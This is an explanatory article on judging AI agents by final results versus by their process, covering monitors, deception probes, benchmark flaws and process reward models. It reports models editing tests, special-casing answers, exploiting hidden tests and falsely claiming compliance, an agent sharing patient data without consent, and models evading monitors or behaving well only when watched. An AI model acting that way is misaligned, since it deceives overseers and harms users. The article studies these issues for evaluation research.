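# Evaluating AI systems by outcome and by process, and whether inspection can be gamed

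## What are outcome-level and process-level evaluation?

To evaluate an AI system, someone gives it a task and scores its performance by a rule. Outcome-level evaluation judges the final result, such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Process-level evaluation judges how the system produced that result, based on its actions, written reasoning or internal computation.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It may search, edit files, send messages and run programs for dozens of steps before it stops, so it often leaves much more process to examine than a model that answers one question at a time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that one correct output from such a system proves nothing, and that evaluators need to know whether it behaves correctly over time and within its constraints. Engineers call the full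 record of one run a trajectory or transcript. The outcome is the state of the world when the run ends. In an example from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an agent writes "Your flight has been booked", and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### One coding agent, four kinds of run

Suppose a small project has a function, `is_prime`, that should report whether a number is prime, but several of its tests fail. A developer asks a coding agent to make them pass. The agent reads the files, edits some of them, runs the tests and stops. An outcome-level grader then runs the tests itself. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, grades solutions this way. A solution succeeds if the failing tests now pass and no others break.

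The agent can write a correct primality check. It can also change the expected answers in the test file, or write a function that recognises the particular numbers in the tests and returns the expected answer for each (special-casing). In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found models of that year doing both. To measure how often models did this, they altered tests to contradict the written specification and told the agents to follow the specification, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut. GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, passed 54% of the altered tasks in one version of the benchmark.

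Some shortcuts produce good code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) documents coding agents that searched the web for the exact title of a bug report, found the fix that a human had already published and requested its text. Copying that fix would remove the bug, but the developer would not learn whether the agent can fix bugs itself.

Crossing good and bad results with sound and unsound processes gives four combinations.

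| The run | Outcome-level evaluation | Process-level evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Good result, sound process: the agent writes a general primality check and tests it | Pass | Pass |
| Good result, unsound process: the agent copies a published repair it was supposed to work out | Pass | Fail, with the step where it fetched the repair |
| Bad result, sound process: the agent finds that a test contradicts the specification, stops and reports it | Fail | Pass |
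| Bad result, unsound process: the agent repeats blind edits and never gets the tests to pass | Fail | Fail, with the point where the work went wrong |

Special-casing doesn't fit neatly into this table. A function that works only for the numbers in the tests is a bad result that passes a weak outcome check, and more tests, hidden from the agent, would expose it. Extra tests would not expose the copied repair, because its code is correct.

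Outcome-level grading can undervalue the honest failure in the third row. It gives a run in which the model stops and flags the task for a human the same zero as a run that ends in confusion. Yet when Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 the option to stop and flag the task, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%.

All four combinations of passing and failing the two checks occur in practice, but some are much more common than others. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 simulated customer-service tasks in which regulations or company rules require certain steps, such as telling a bank customer that a dispute needs written confirmation and where to send it. It grades the final records and the conversation separately. Its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 imply that 25 runs passed both checks, 52 passed only on outcome, 1 passed only on process and 42 failed both, so an outcome-only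 grader would have counted 77 successes. The process verdicts can be wrong, because they depend partly on a language model's judgment. A human expert who reviewed 120 runs from the benchmark's development agreed with that model on about 88% of them.

A process-level evaluation also needs a standard for sound work, and that standard can be wrong. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compared coding runs with a map of other successful runs on the same task. It classed 122 of 1,136 passing runs as "lucky" for faults such as blind retries or a missing final check, but attributed 15 of them to a valid approach missing from the map. Its scoring also treats orderly work as sound, so a run that cheated in an orderly way could score well. Because agents can find valid approaches that a standard omits, Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of steps and often prefers to grade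 what the agent produced. Outcome graders also make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key held a longer decimal. After Anthropic fixed several such faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, the score was 95%.

### Three layers of process evidence

Actions are the most accessible evidence, because whoever operates the agent can keep a log of its commands, edits, test results and finished files. In the `is_prime` case, the log would show the agent opening the test file and changing an expected value, but not why it did so. An agent that reads the test file before writing any code may be checking what the developer wants or collecting answers to copy, and the log entry is the same in both cases. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing agents by their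 behaviour, concedes that such an audit cannot detect faulty reasoning behind a correct output.

Chain of thought (CoT) can fill part of that gap. It is the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, it helps the model plan, compare alternatives and recover from ambiguity. A coding agent may write in its CoT that it will return fixed answers for the tested numbers. CoT is less accessible than actions. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users of its hosted models get only a summary. The raw text is available for gpt-oss, which anyone can run because OpenAI has published its parameters.

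It is hard to know how much this text leaves out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that misbehaving models often state their intentions outright. The paper adds that nobody knows how much of this happens because hard tasks force models to reason in writing, and how much is a habit that later models could lose. When a suspicious action comes with innocent reasoning, then, the agent may be innocent or the record may be incomplete. Errors in the text can also make a run look worse than it is. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found faulty claims in 96.7% of the coding runs that solved their task. Many did no harm, because the agent corrected itself later or the final code did not depend on the claim. In other runs, the reasoning stated the mistake behind a defect that the tests had missed.

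Both depend on the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model passes through a stack of layers as it processes text. Activations exist at every word, even where the model writes nothing about its plans. Reading them requires access to the running model, which the developer has and can grant to an outside auditor. If the model is published, anyone can have that access. Activations aren't labeled, so a researcher has to find out which patterns go with deception and which with, say, a formal writing style. They also don't record what happened to the files.

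### How a monitor and a probe work

A monitor is a model or program that reads a trajectory or a chain of thought and scores how suspicious it is. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one. After each step of the agent's run, a second language model receives the transcript so far, without the agent's private reasoning, and returns a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The operator picks a threshold, and steps that score above it raise an alarm.

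A CoT monitor works the same way on the reasoning text. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) includes the instructions for one. The monitor receives a programming task and the thoughts of a "student", and must decide whether the student tried to cheat the tests. It checks whether the student mentioned hardcoding outputs or writing a solution specific to the tests. It also counts the student as cheating if the thoughts contain no detailed general solution, so it would flag an honest model that reasons briefly. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried did worse on harder tasks, catching 86–89% of the cheating on short, self-contained problems and 42–65% on larger projects with many files.

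A probe reads activations instead of text. Researchers first collect examples with labels, for instance honest and deceptive responses. They run each one through the model and save the activations at a chosen layer and word; *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) takes the last word of the response, when the model has committed itself. Then they fit a small classifier to the saved numbers. The most common kind is logistic regression, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) writes as

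P(deceptive | *h*) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations and *w* is the list of weights, one per activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a probability. Training the probe finds the *w* and *b* that best separate the labelled examples, without changing the model under inspection.

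Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so its denial was a lie and the other model's was true. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and a reader could not tell from the text which model was lying. A more elaborate probe than the formula above separated the two with an AUROC of 99.5%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, so guessing would give 50%.

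A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to limit time-wasting false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 97.9%, but it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of innocent turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) also warns that nearly all the deceptive responses in one of its datasets came from one experimental condition, so a probe could score well there by recognising the condition rather than deception.

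### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning uses scores to train a model. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The algorithm uses only the scores, so nobody needs to show the model a correct solution. If special-casing earns the same score as a real primality check, training reinforces either one when the model finds it.

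Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. *SpecBench* (2026) describes an extreme case in which agents stored the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing the real program. Researchers use the term for behaviour in ordinary tests as well as during training, and they disagree about what it covers. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding model, counts three things as reward hacking: raising the score without solving the problem, obtaining the official solution or hidden tests by a forbidden route, and tampering with the measurement. It also separates attempts from hacks that could have worked. For example, its grader discards any changes an agent makes to the hidden test files, so rewriting them doesn't raise the score. Such an attempt is visible in the trajectory but not in the outcome score.

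### Four uses of one inspection

Developers with a working monitor for the `is_prime` agent can use its scores in several ways. The mildest is diagnosis, in which they read the suspicious runs and look for the cause without setting a pass mark. Anthropic's engineers similarly read transcripts to learn whether a run failed because the agent made a real mistake or because the grader rejected a valid answer.

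The same scores can help a team choose between models. When Sahoo and colleagues ranked eight models by the quality of their successful runs instead of by pass rate, every model's rank changed, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from third to sixth. They also propose using their scores to filter the runs that developers feed back into training. This would make the inspection a training signal, as it would be if the monitor's score were part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

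Certification, or sign-off, is the use of the inspection to decide whether anyone may release or rely on the system. El Filali and Bedar describe evaluation in this role as "not merely diagnostic but decisional". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to do such work with access to model internals.

The same monitor, with the same instructions, can serve all four uses, but a bad score has different consequences in each. In diagnosis, it leads a developer to look for a fault. In selection, it rules the model out. In training, it changes the model, and in certification, it gives a company a reason to keep adjusting the model until the score improves. The score can improve because the agent has stopped cheating, or because it now cheats in a way the monitor does not detect. A model might also recognise the inspection and behave well only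 while it lasts. Economists call part of this worry Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. For AI systems, experiments can test whether an inspection that finds real faults in diagnosis still finds them when its verdict is used to select, train or certify the model.

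## What do final results miss, and what does examining the run add?

Outcome-level evaluation can pass bad work when an agent exploits the scorer or breaks a rule that the scorer does not check, and it can fail good work when the scorer requires something the task didn't specify. A score of 80% may include both kinds of error, and the score alone doesn't show how many of each there are.

### Tests that fail correct code

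SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real Python bug reports, was a corrected version of an older benchmark. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems for OpenAI, with three engineers assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems.

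OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems.

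The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a detail of the original programmer's solution. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so an agent that fixes the bug without using that name fails with an import error before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original programmer fixed three at once, and the tests check all three.

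The 59.4% rate applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where faulty tests would be most common. That is 82 problems, so at least about 16% of the full 500 have faulty tests. The best model at the time was failing about 19% of the 500.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that the parameter was added around version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check for the new behaviour. The code was right, but the reasoning showed that the model was drawing on its memory of the project's history. OpenAI then probed three other models, including ones from Anthropic and Google, and found that all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

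OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes these two problems as failures of outcome validity and task validity. A benchmark has outcome validity if its results correctly show whether the agent completed the task. It has task validity if completing the task requires the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. The `get_annotation` test lacks outcome validity, and a bug whose fix the model has memorised lacks task validity. The paper gives benchmark builders a checklist for both, and reports that such flaws can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. On the airline tasks of τ-bench,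 a simulated customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, because some of the simulated customers request things the airline must refuse, and the correct final database is then unchanged. Anyone who read one of those runs would have seen that the agent had done nothing.

### One model, three time horizons

The largest published gap between ways of scoring the same runs comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can run without stopping. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, so the estimate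 for a strong model depends heavily on a few very long tasks.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model the group had tested with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

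METR then had to decide how to count those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating runs as failures measures what the model achieves within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting them as successes measures how often the model can get the scorer to record a pass, so finding a leaked answer earns as much credit as days of engineering. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

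The choice affects any comparison between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The other figure, over 270 hours, is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

An evaluator who saw only the scores would never have faced this choice, because the scorer gives honest and cheating passes the same mark. The evaluator would have fitted the curve, arrived at more than 270 hours and had no reason to suspect a lower figure. METR could calculate the alternatives only because it looked for cheating in the runs and labelled it.

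The labels may also miss some cheating, which would count as success in all three rows, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is beyond the range of its tasks, and the interval around the middle one runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. The lowest depends on which cheating METR caught and on a decision to treat all of it as evidence of inability.

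Examining the runs showed that the headline number was unreliable but did not produce a reliable replacement. METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

### Correct results by forbidden routes

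GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting faults in the tests. An agent can also pass undeservedly when the scorer works as intended, if it breaks a rule of the task in a way that the final result doesn't show.

Patient advocacy has many such rules. An advocate who helps someone get a walker has to find out which insurer pays, obtain a prescription and place the order, and needs the patient's permission before sharing any records. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases built from real ones that expert advocates had reviewed. The agent starts with a short brief and a few contacts and has to learn everything else by asking. Whenever it acts, a program checks whether it has the necessary permission, whether a confirmed source supports the facts it is using, and whether the case prohibits the action. A run earns a strict pass only if it reaches every required outcome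 and breaks none of these rules.

They ran 14 recent models three times on each case, for a total of 1,974 runs. The agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those (28%). Claude Opus 5 had the best outcome score, 81.6%, compared with 66.0% for xAI's Grok 4.6, but the two models tied at 52.5% on strict passes. The share of successful runs that broke a rule rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest.

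Vasudevan and colleagues describe a run in which a patient who wants a mobility scooter authorises the agent, Claude Opus 5, to deal with his primary care office. The agent ticked a box on a consent form certifying that he had reviewed when the authority ends and how to revoke it, though it had never discussed either with him. It later booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, citing the consent he had given for the primary care office. All sixteen runs that reached every required outcome in this case included a false authorisation on that form.

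Because the program records where each violation happened, the researchers could also test explanations for the violations. The records don't support the explanation that agents cut corners to save effort or because they were running out of steps. Successful runs with violations were longer than those without, at 80 steps against 56, and the first permission failure typically came 42% of the way through. Ignorance of the rules explains only part of the problem, since 29% of the runs in which agents opened a guide on consent still had a permission failure, compared with 39% of the other runs.

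Planning seems to matter more. When the researchers gave two of the models a verified safe route through each case, the strict pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. A developer who saw only the outcome scores would not have known to work on planning and consent.

Some of the benchmark's results are hard to interpret because it has no human baseline. In seven of the hard cases, agents reached the required outcomes 52 times but never earned a strict pass, and the permission failures in each case almost always involved the same permission. The models may share a blind spot, or the simulation may require a request that many human advocates would not think to make, although a program had confirmed that every case had a safe route.

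*Beyond Task Completion* found a similar pattern by rescoring runs on τ-bench, an existing benchmark. Its researchers ran three models four times on each airline and retail task. They kept the benchmark's own verdict on whether the agent had succeeded, then had GPT-5 read the transcripts and apply six further tests. Four concerned integrity: whether the agent obeyed the company's policy, described that policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, and reported data accurately. The other two covered whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. A success that failed any of the six counted as "corrupt".

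Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. After rescoring, GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%, moving Mistral from above Kimi-K2-Thinking to below it. Consistency fell more steeply. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58% of the retail tasks, but did so without a violation on 24%.

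The kinds of violation differed between models. GPT-5 often promised to take an action the customer had confirmed and then never did, whereas Mistral invented flight details and got refund sums wrong. These faults need different fixes, but the original scores counted all the runs containing them as passes.

### What agents claim about their own method

Users who can't see a log of the run have to rely on the agent's own account, which is often wrong even about the outcome. In 717 of the BABA-Bench runs, the agent clearly claimed in its closing summary that the case was complete, but the case was incomplete in 233 of them (32%).

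Claims about method are harder to check. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) studied instructions about how to do a task, such as an auditor's request that an assistant open each of 50 files individually. The assistant could comply or use a tool that processed the whole batch in one call. Shin compared the models' written promises with the tool log, and defined the compliance gap as the percentage of sessions in which the model promised to follow the method minus the percentage in which it did. Under the default wording, none of the six models complied in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to comply in all ten of its sessions, a gap of 100 percentage points.

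That headline result needs some caution because Shin summarises the default wording as "check these files", so it is unclear how firmly the models were told to read each file individually. When the instruction explicitly prohibited batch reading, compliance was 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, 10% for Llama 3.3 and zero for GPT-4o. All six models are also older than those in BABA-Bench, and Shin is the sole author.

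The differences between types of task are more informative. The full study covers 2,031 sessions, and its main comparison uses five kinds of instruction. Averaged over the six models, compliance was 0% for reading files one at a time, 4% for masking personal data before analysing it, 20% for reading three sources separately before comparing them, 63% for reporting after each file and 97% for recording a reason for each decision. The masking task had no batch tool, so the availability of a quicker tool can't explain why models skipped that step. Shin attributes the differences to training that rewards text people like, since a written reason is visible in the text and a masking step is not. A simpler reading is that an instruction to record reasons requires a written product, so even an outcome check could show whether the model had obeyed it.

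Shin then tested whether people could detect the difference from the text alone. Nine volunteers without special expertise judged 29 items as compliant, partly compliant or falsely compliant. The majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Random guessing would probably have got a few right, so the raters seem to have leaned towards suspicion. Six language models given the same text averaged between 40% and 53% correct, compared with about 33% for guessing. A program that read the tool logs got at least 95% correct.

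The paper also offers a proof that no reader of the text could do the job. Let *Y* be the text and *B* the behaviour in the log. The part of the behaviour that the text does not predict is

*D* = *B* − E[*B* | *Y*]

where E[*B* | *Y*] is the best prediction of the behaviour from the text. The theorem states that *I*(*D*; *f*(*Y*)) = 0, which means that any judgment *f* based only on the text carries no information about *D*. But the proof assumes that *D* is independent of the text, so the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption. It also doesn't establish how large *D* is. If an agent's report mentions an error that appears only in the 43rd file, the text is decent evidence that the agent read that file. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that logs are far better evidence of method than the agent's description of it.

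The logs made the gap easy to study and, in some cases, easy to close. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to about 75%. In a separate test, a single correction during the session restored compliance in all 30 sessions that used the default wording.

### The case against scoring the process

Process scores have errors of their own, and a sceptic can find many of them in the same studies.

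A process standard can penalise valid work. Some of the passing coding runs that Sahoo and colleagues studied were what they call "efficient-but-atypical", meaning direct, correct solutions that follow an unusual path. A score based only on resemblance to known solutions would have marked these down, but the researchers' full score separates them from the "lucky" runs. BABA-Bench avoids much of the problem by prescribing no route. It lists what the agent must not do and accepts alternative end states where the case allows them. But somebody has to write the prohibitions in advance, precisely enough for a program to check. The cases also contain 134 rules of conduct that require judgment about the conversation, and the grade excludes all of them.

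A strict process score can also treat trivial faults like serious ones. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, that had perfect scores on a successor to τ-bench, and found procedural violations in 48 of them (83%). The most frequent violation across all runs was messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which the system's protocol forbids but which may not affect the customer. Another was doing arithmetic without the required calculator tool. In one example, the agent correctly wrote that $248 + $259 = $507. The rule may still be sensible, since the next sum could be wrong, but breaking it is much less serious than giving a clinic a patient's details without consent. *Beyond Task Completion* has the same weakness, because any violation it counts cancels a success, regardless of severity. The paper suggests weighting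 violations by risk as a next step.

A program can check a permission or a tool call, but checking whether an agent described a refund policy correctly requires interpreting language, so another language model usually does it. El Filali and Bedar warn that such evaluations inherit the judge's biases and failure modes. In *Beyond Task Completion*, people confirmed 89.3% of a random sample of 150 of the judge's assessments. They also reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had called corrupt and upheld between 93.8% and 95.2%, depending on the model. Some of the judge's errors were about wording, such as treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims. The second review could not reveal violations that the judge had missed. GPT-5 was also both the judge and the best-scoring of the three models, which is a concern, although the human checks suggest that it did little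 harm.

Reading runs also takes a lot of work. The 14 models in BABA-Bench averaged about 76 steps per run, so a person reading all 1,974 runs would have to read roughly 150,000 steps. El Filali and Bedar describe expert review as the best form of human evaluation but too slow and costly for continuous use, and report that teams mostly use it to check cheaper methods. With automatic rules, people do the work earlier. Experts had to annotate every BABA-Bench case before any model ran, but the grading then needed no judge, and the runs cost between about $28 and $770 per model. Outcome tests can also require human work that is easy to overlook. The SWE-bench Verified audit required at least 828 individual reviews to find out which of 138 problems had sound tests.

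The last objection is that good conduct doesn't guarantee a good result. In the airline tasks of *Beyond Task Completion*, Kimi described its actions accurately in 96% of runs and GPT-5 in 93%, yet Kimi completed 48% of the tasks and GPT-5 completed 60%. Mistral answered customers' questions in 99% of its runs but completed only 40%. Agents also stop too early. Of the 1,053 BABA-Bench runs that missed a required outcome, 744 ended because the agent declared the case finished while work remained. Both studies therefore use process checks in addition to the outcome test.

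### Which evidence suits which task

Outcome evidence is better when the final product contains everything that matters and someone can check it thoroughly. For example, if a sorting function gives correct results on a large set of hidden inputs, runs fast enough and leaves the rest of the project unchanged, its user has little reason to care how many failed approaches the agent tried. A process score would mostly add false alarms about unusual methods. Effort is better spent on the tests in this case, and reading failed runs is one way to find tests that reject correct code.

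Examining the run matters more when the question is about the model's ability rather than the product. A remembered patch still fixes the developer's bug, but it is no evidence that the model can fix unfamiliar ones, so a researcher has to look at how the model produced it. The GPT-5.6 Sol result also concerns ability. The successful runs most worth reading are those on the longest and hardest tasks, because they affect the ability estimate most and because a surprising success is more likely to have an unintended explanation.

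Evaluators need process evidence when harm can happen during the run. If an agent orders the correct scooter but sends medical records to the wrong clinic, the correct order does not undo the disclosure, and the final state may not show it. The same applies if the agent spends money without approval, or deletes files and later restores them. In these tasks, how the agent does the work is part of what the user asked for, so the log has to count towards the verdict. A clean log is weaker evidence if the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

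Some results can't be checked before someone has to rely on them. Suppose an agent reviews 50 files and reports that it found no errors. The report would be the same whether the agent read all of them or only three, and an error might not be discovered for years. An evaluator can plant errors in a trial set to see whether the agent finds them, as Shin did. With real files, the best evidence available is the tool log, which can show that the agent opened each file but not that it understood the contents.

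## Does rewarding correct steps work better than rewarding correct answers?

Developers can use step scores to train a model as well as to check its runs. Researchers first compared this kind of training with rewarding final answers on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a person can check each line. Step scores improved the reasoning and, with enough labelled data, the answers too. But those experiments did not optimize models heavily against the step grader. When later researchers did, the models learned to raise their scores without reasoning any better.

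### How a reward model scores a solution

A reward model is trained to score another model's work. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from solutions labelled correct or incorrect by their final answer, which a program can check against an answer key. A process reward model (PRM) learns from a label on each step. In the early studies, people wrote those labels by reading the solutions line by line.

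Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 15 rolls, and the question is how many are left. The correct working is 48 − 15 = 33. A model writes:

1. 6 × 8 = 46, so the baker made 46 rolls.
2. 46 − 15 = 33, so 33 rolls are left.

The result in line 1 is two too low, and the subtraction in line 2 comes out two too high, so the errors cancel. Because the final answer, 33, matches the key, this solution would be labelled correct in the ORM's training data. A person labelling steps for the PRM would mark line 1 as wrong.

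A trained PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, and its users have to combine these into one score. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplied them. If the baker's two lines got 0.10 and 0.20, the solution would score 0.02, while a sound solution with 0.98 and 0.97 would score 0.95. Multiplying penalises longer solutions, since ten steps at 0.97 each give 0.74 and twenty give 0.54. Using the lowest step score avoids this, but the choice made little difference in the paper's tests (78.2% of problems solved with the product, 77.6% with the minimum).

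The simplest use of the score is ranking. A model writes many solutions to a problem, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the reward for step *t* as

*r*ₜ = log *q*ₜ

where *q*ₜ is the PRM's probability that the step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. A step at 0.98 costs the model 0.02 and a step at 0.10 costs it 2.3, so the training algorithm gets information about where the solution went wrong. Added up over a solution, these rewards equal the logarithm of the product that Lightman and colleagues used for ranking.

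Ranking leaves the model that writes the solutions unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning can teach it to exploit the grader's mistakes.

### Two comparisons, two results

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first full comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. Human annotators estimated the second rate from 200 correctly answered problems per model.

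The researchers' most outcome-based model started with five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote many solutions to each training problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with the right answer, then repeated the cycle. The most process-based model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. The researchers then used reward models to choose among 96 solutions per problem, and in some versions they trained the model on the solutions or steps that scored highest.

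| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training against the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
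| Imitation, then training against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training gave almost the same rate of wrong answers, but the model trained only on answers made more reasoning mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer. In one solution, it wrote "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the correct total of 12 face masks. The rates of reasoning mistakes are noisy because annotators often disagreed. The answer-only model's rate was 19.8%, but it would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a fault and 31.7% if one was enough.

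The outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) did nearly as well as the process-supervised one (PRM), even on steps. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels, on which it had trained, only 77% of the time. They suspect that the ORM learned to check steps without step labels because recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad steps more often lead to results that people rate highly.

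Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for step labels. They used models based on GPT-4 and MATH, a harder set of problems, and their annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current PRM, to get more from each label. The final PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM picked a correct solution for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The ORM did worse than voting in calculus, chemistry and physics, and beat it overall only because of the maths competition questions.

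The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so these results don't isolate the effect of the labels. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used their large PRM in place of human annotators and labelled the same sets of solutions in three ways. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Labels that marked a solution correct only if every step passed came second, and labels based on the final answer, under which the baker's solution would have counted as correct, came last.

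Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the earlier study mainly to scale. Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels, about one-eightieth as many as Lightman and colleagues. The smaller experiment suggests that a few step labels do about as well as many answer labels, which fits the DeepMind result, and that step labels do better as their number grows. Difficulty probably matters too. When most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, the label "wrong" gives a reward model very little information, while a step label shows where the error is. However, the OpenAI team graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so its result is about correct answers, while the DeepMind study found the advantage in correct steps.

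### The safety argument

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented the result as good news for safety. Rewarding outcomes may reinforce a bad process that happens to produce good results, while rewarding steps trains a model directly to follow reasoning that people endorse. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, and developers under competitive pressure may refuse to use them for that reason. In mathematics the tax seemed to be negative, since the supposedly safer method also found more correct answers. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far this would extend beyond mathematics.

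The experiment did not test this argument's central claim. Lightman and colleagues used the process reward model only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so they did not observe how a model's reasoning changes when its reward depends on a step grader.

Uesato and colleagues make a different argument, that judging each action can remove an incentive for tampering. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction over many conversations could raise its reward by steering the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a person instead scores each action on its own merits, an action earns no extra reward from the change it later causes in the user's preferences, so training does not favour the manipulation. This works only if the judge understands each action well enough to score it. They also caution that written steps may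 not match the model's internal computation, and if developers penalise suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out of the text.

### Why DeepSeek rejected process reward models

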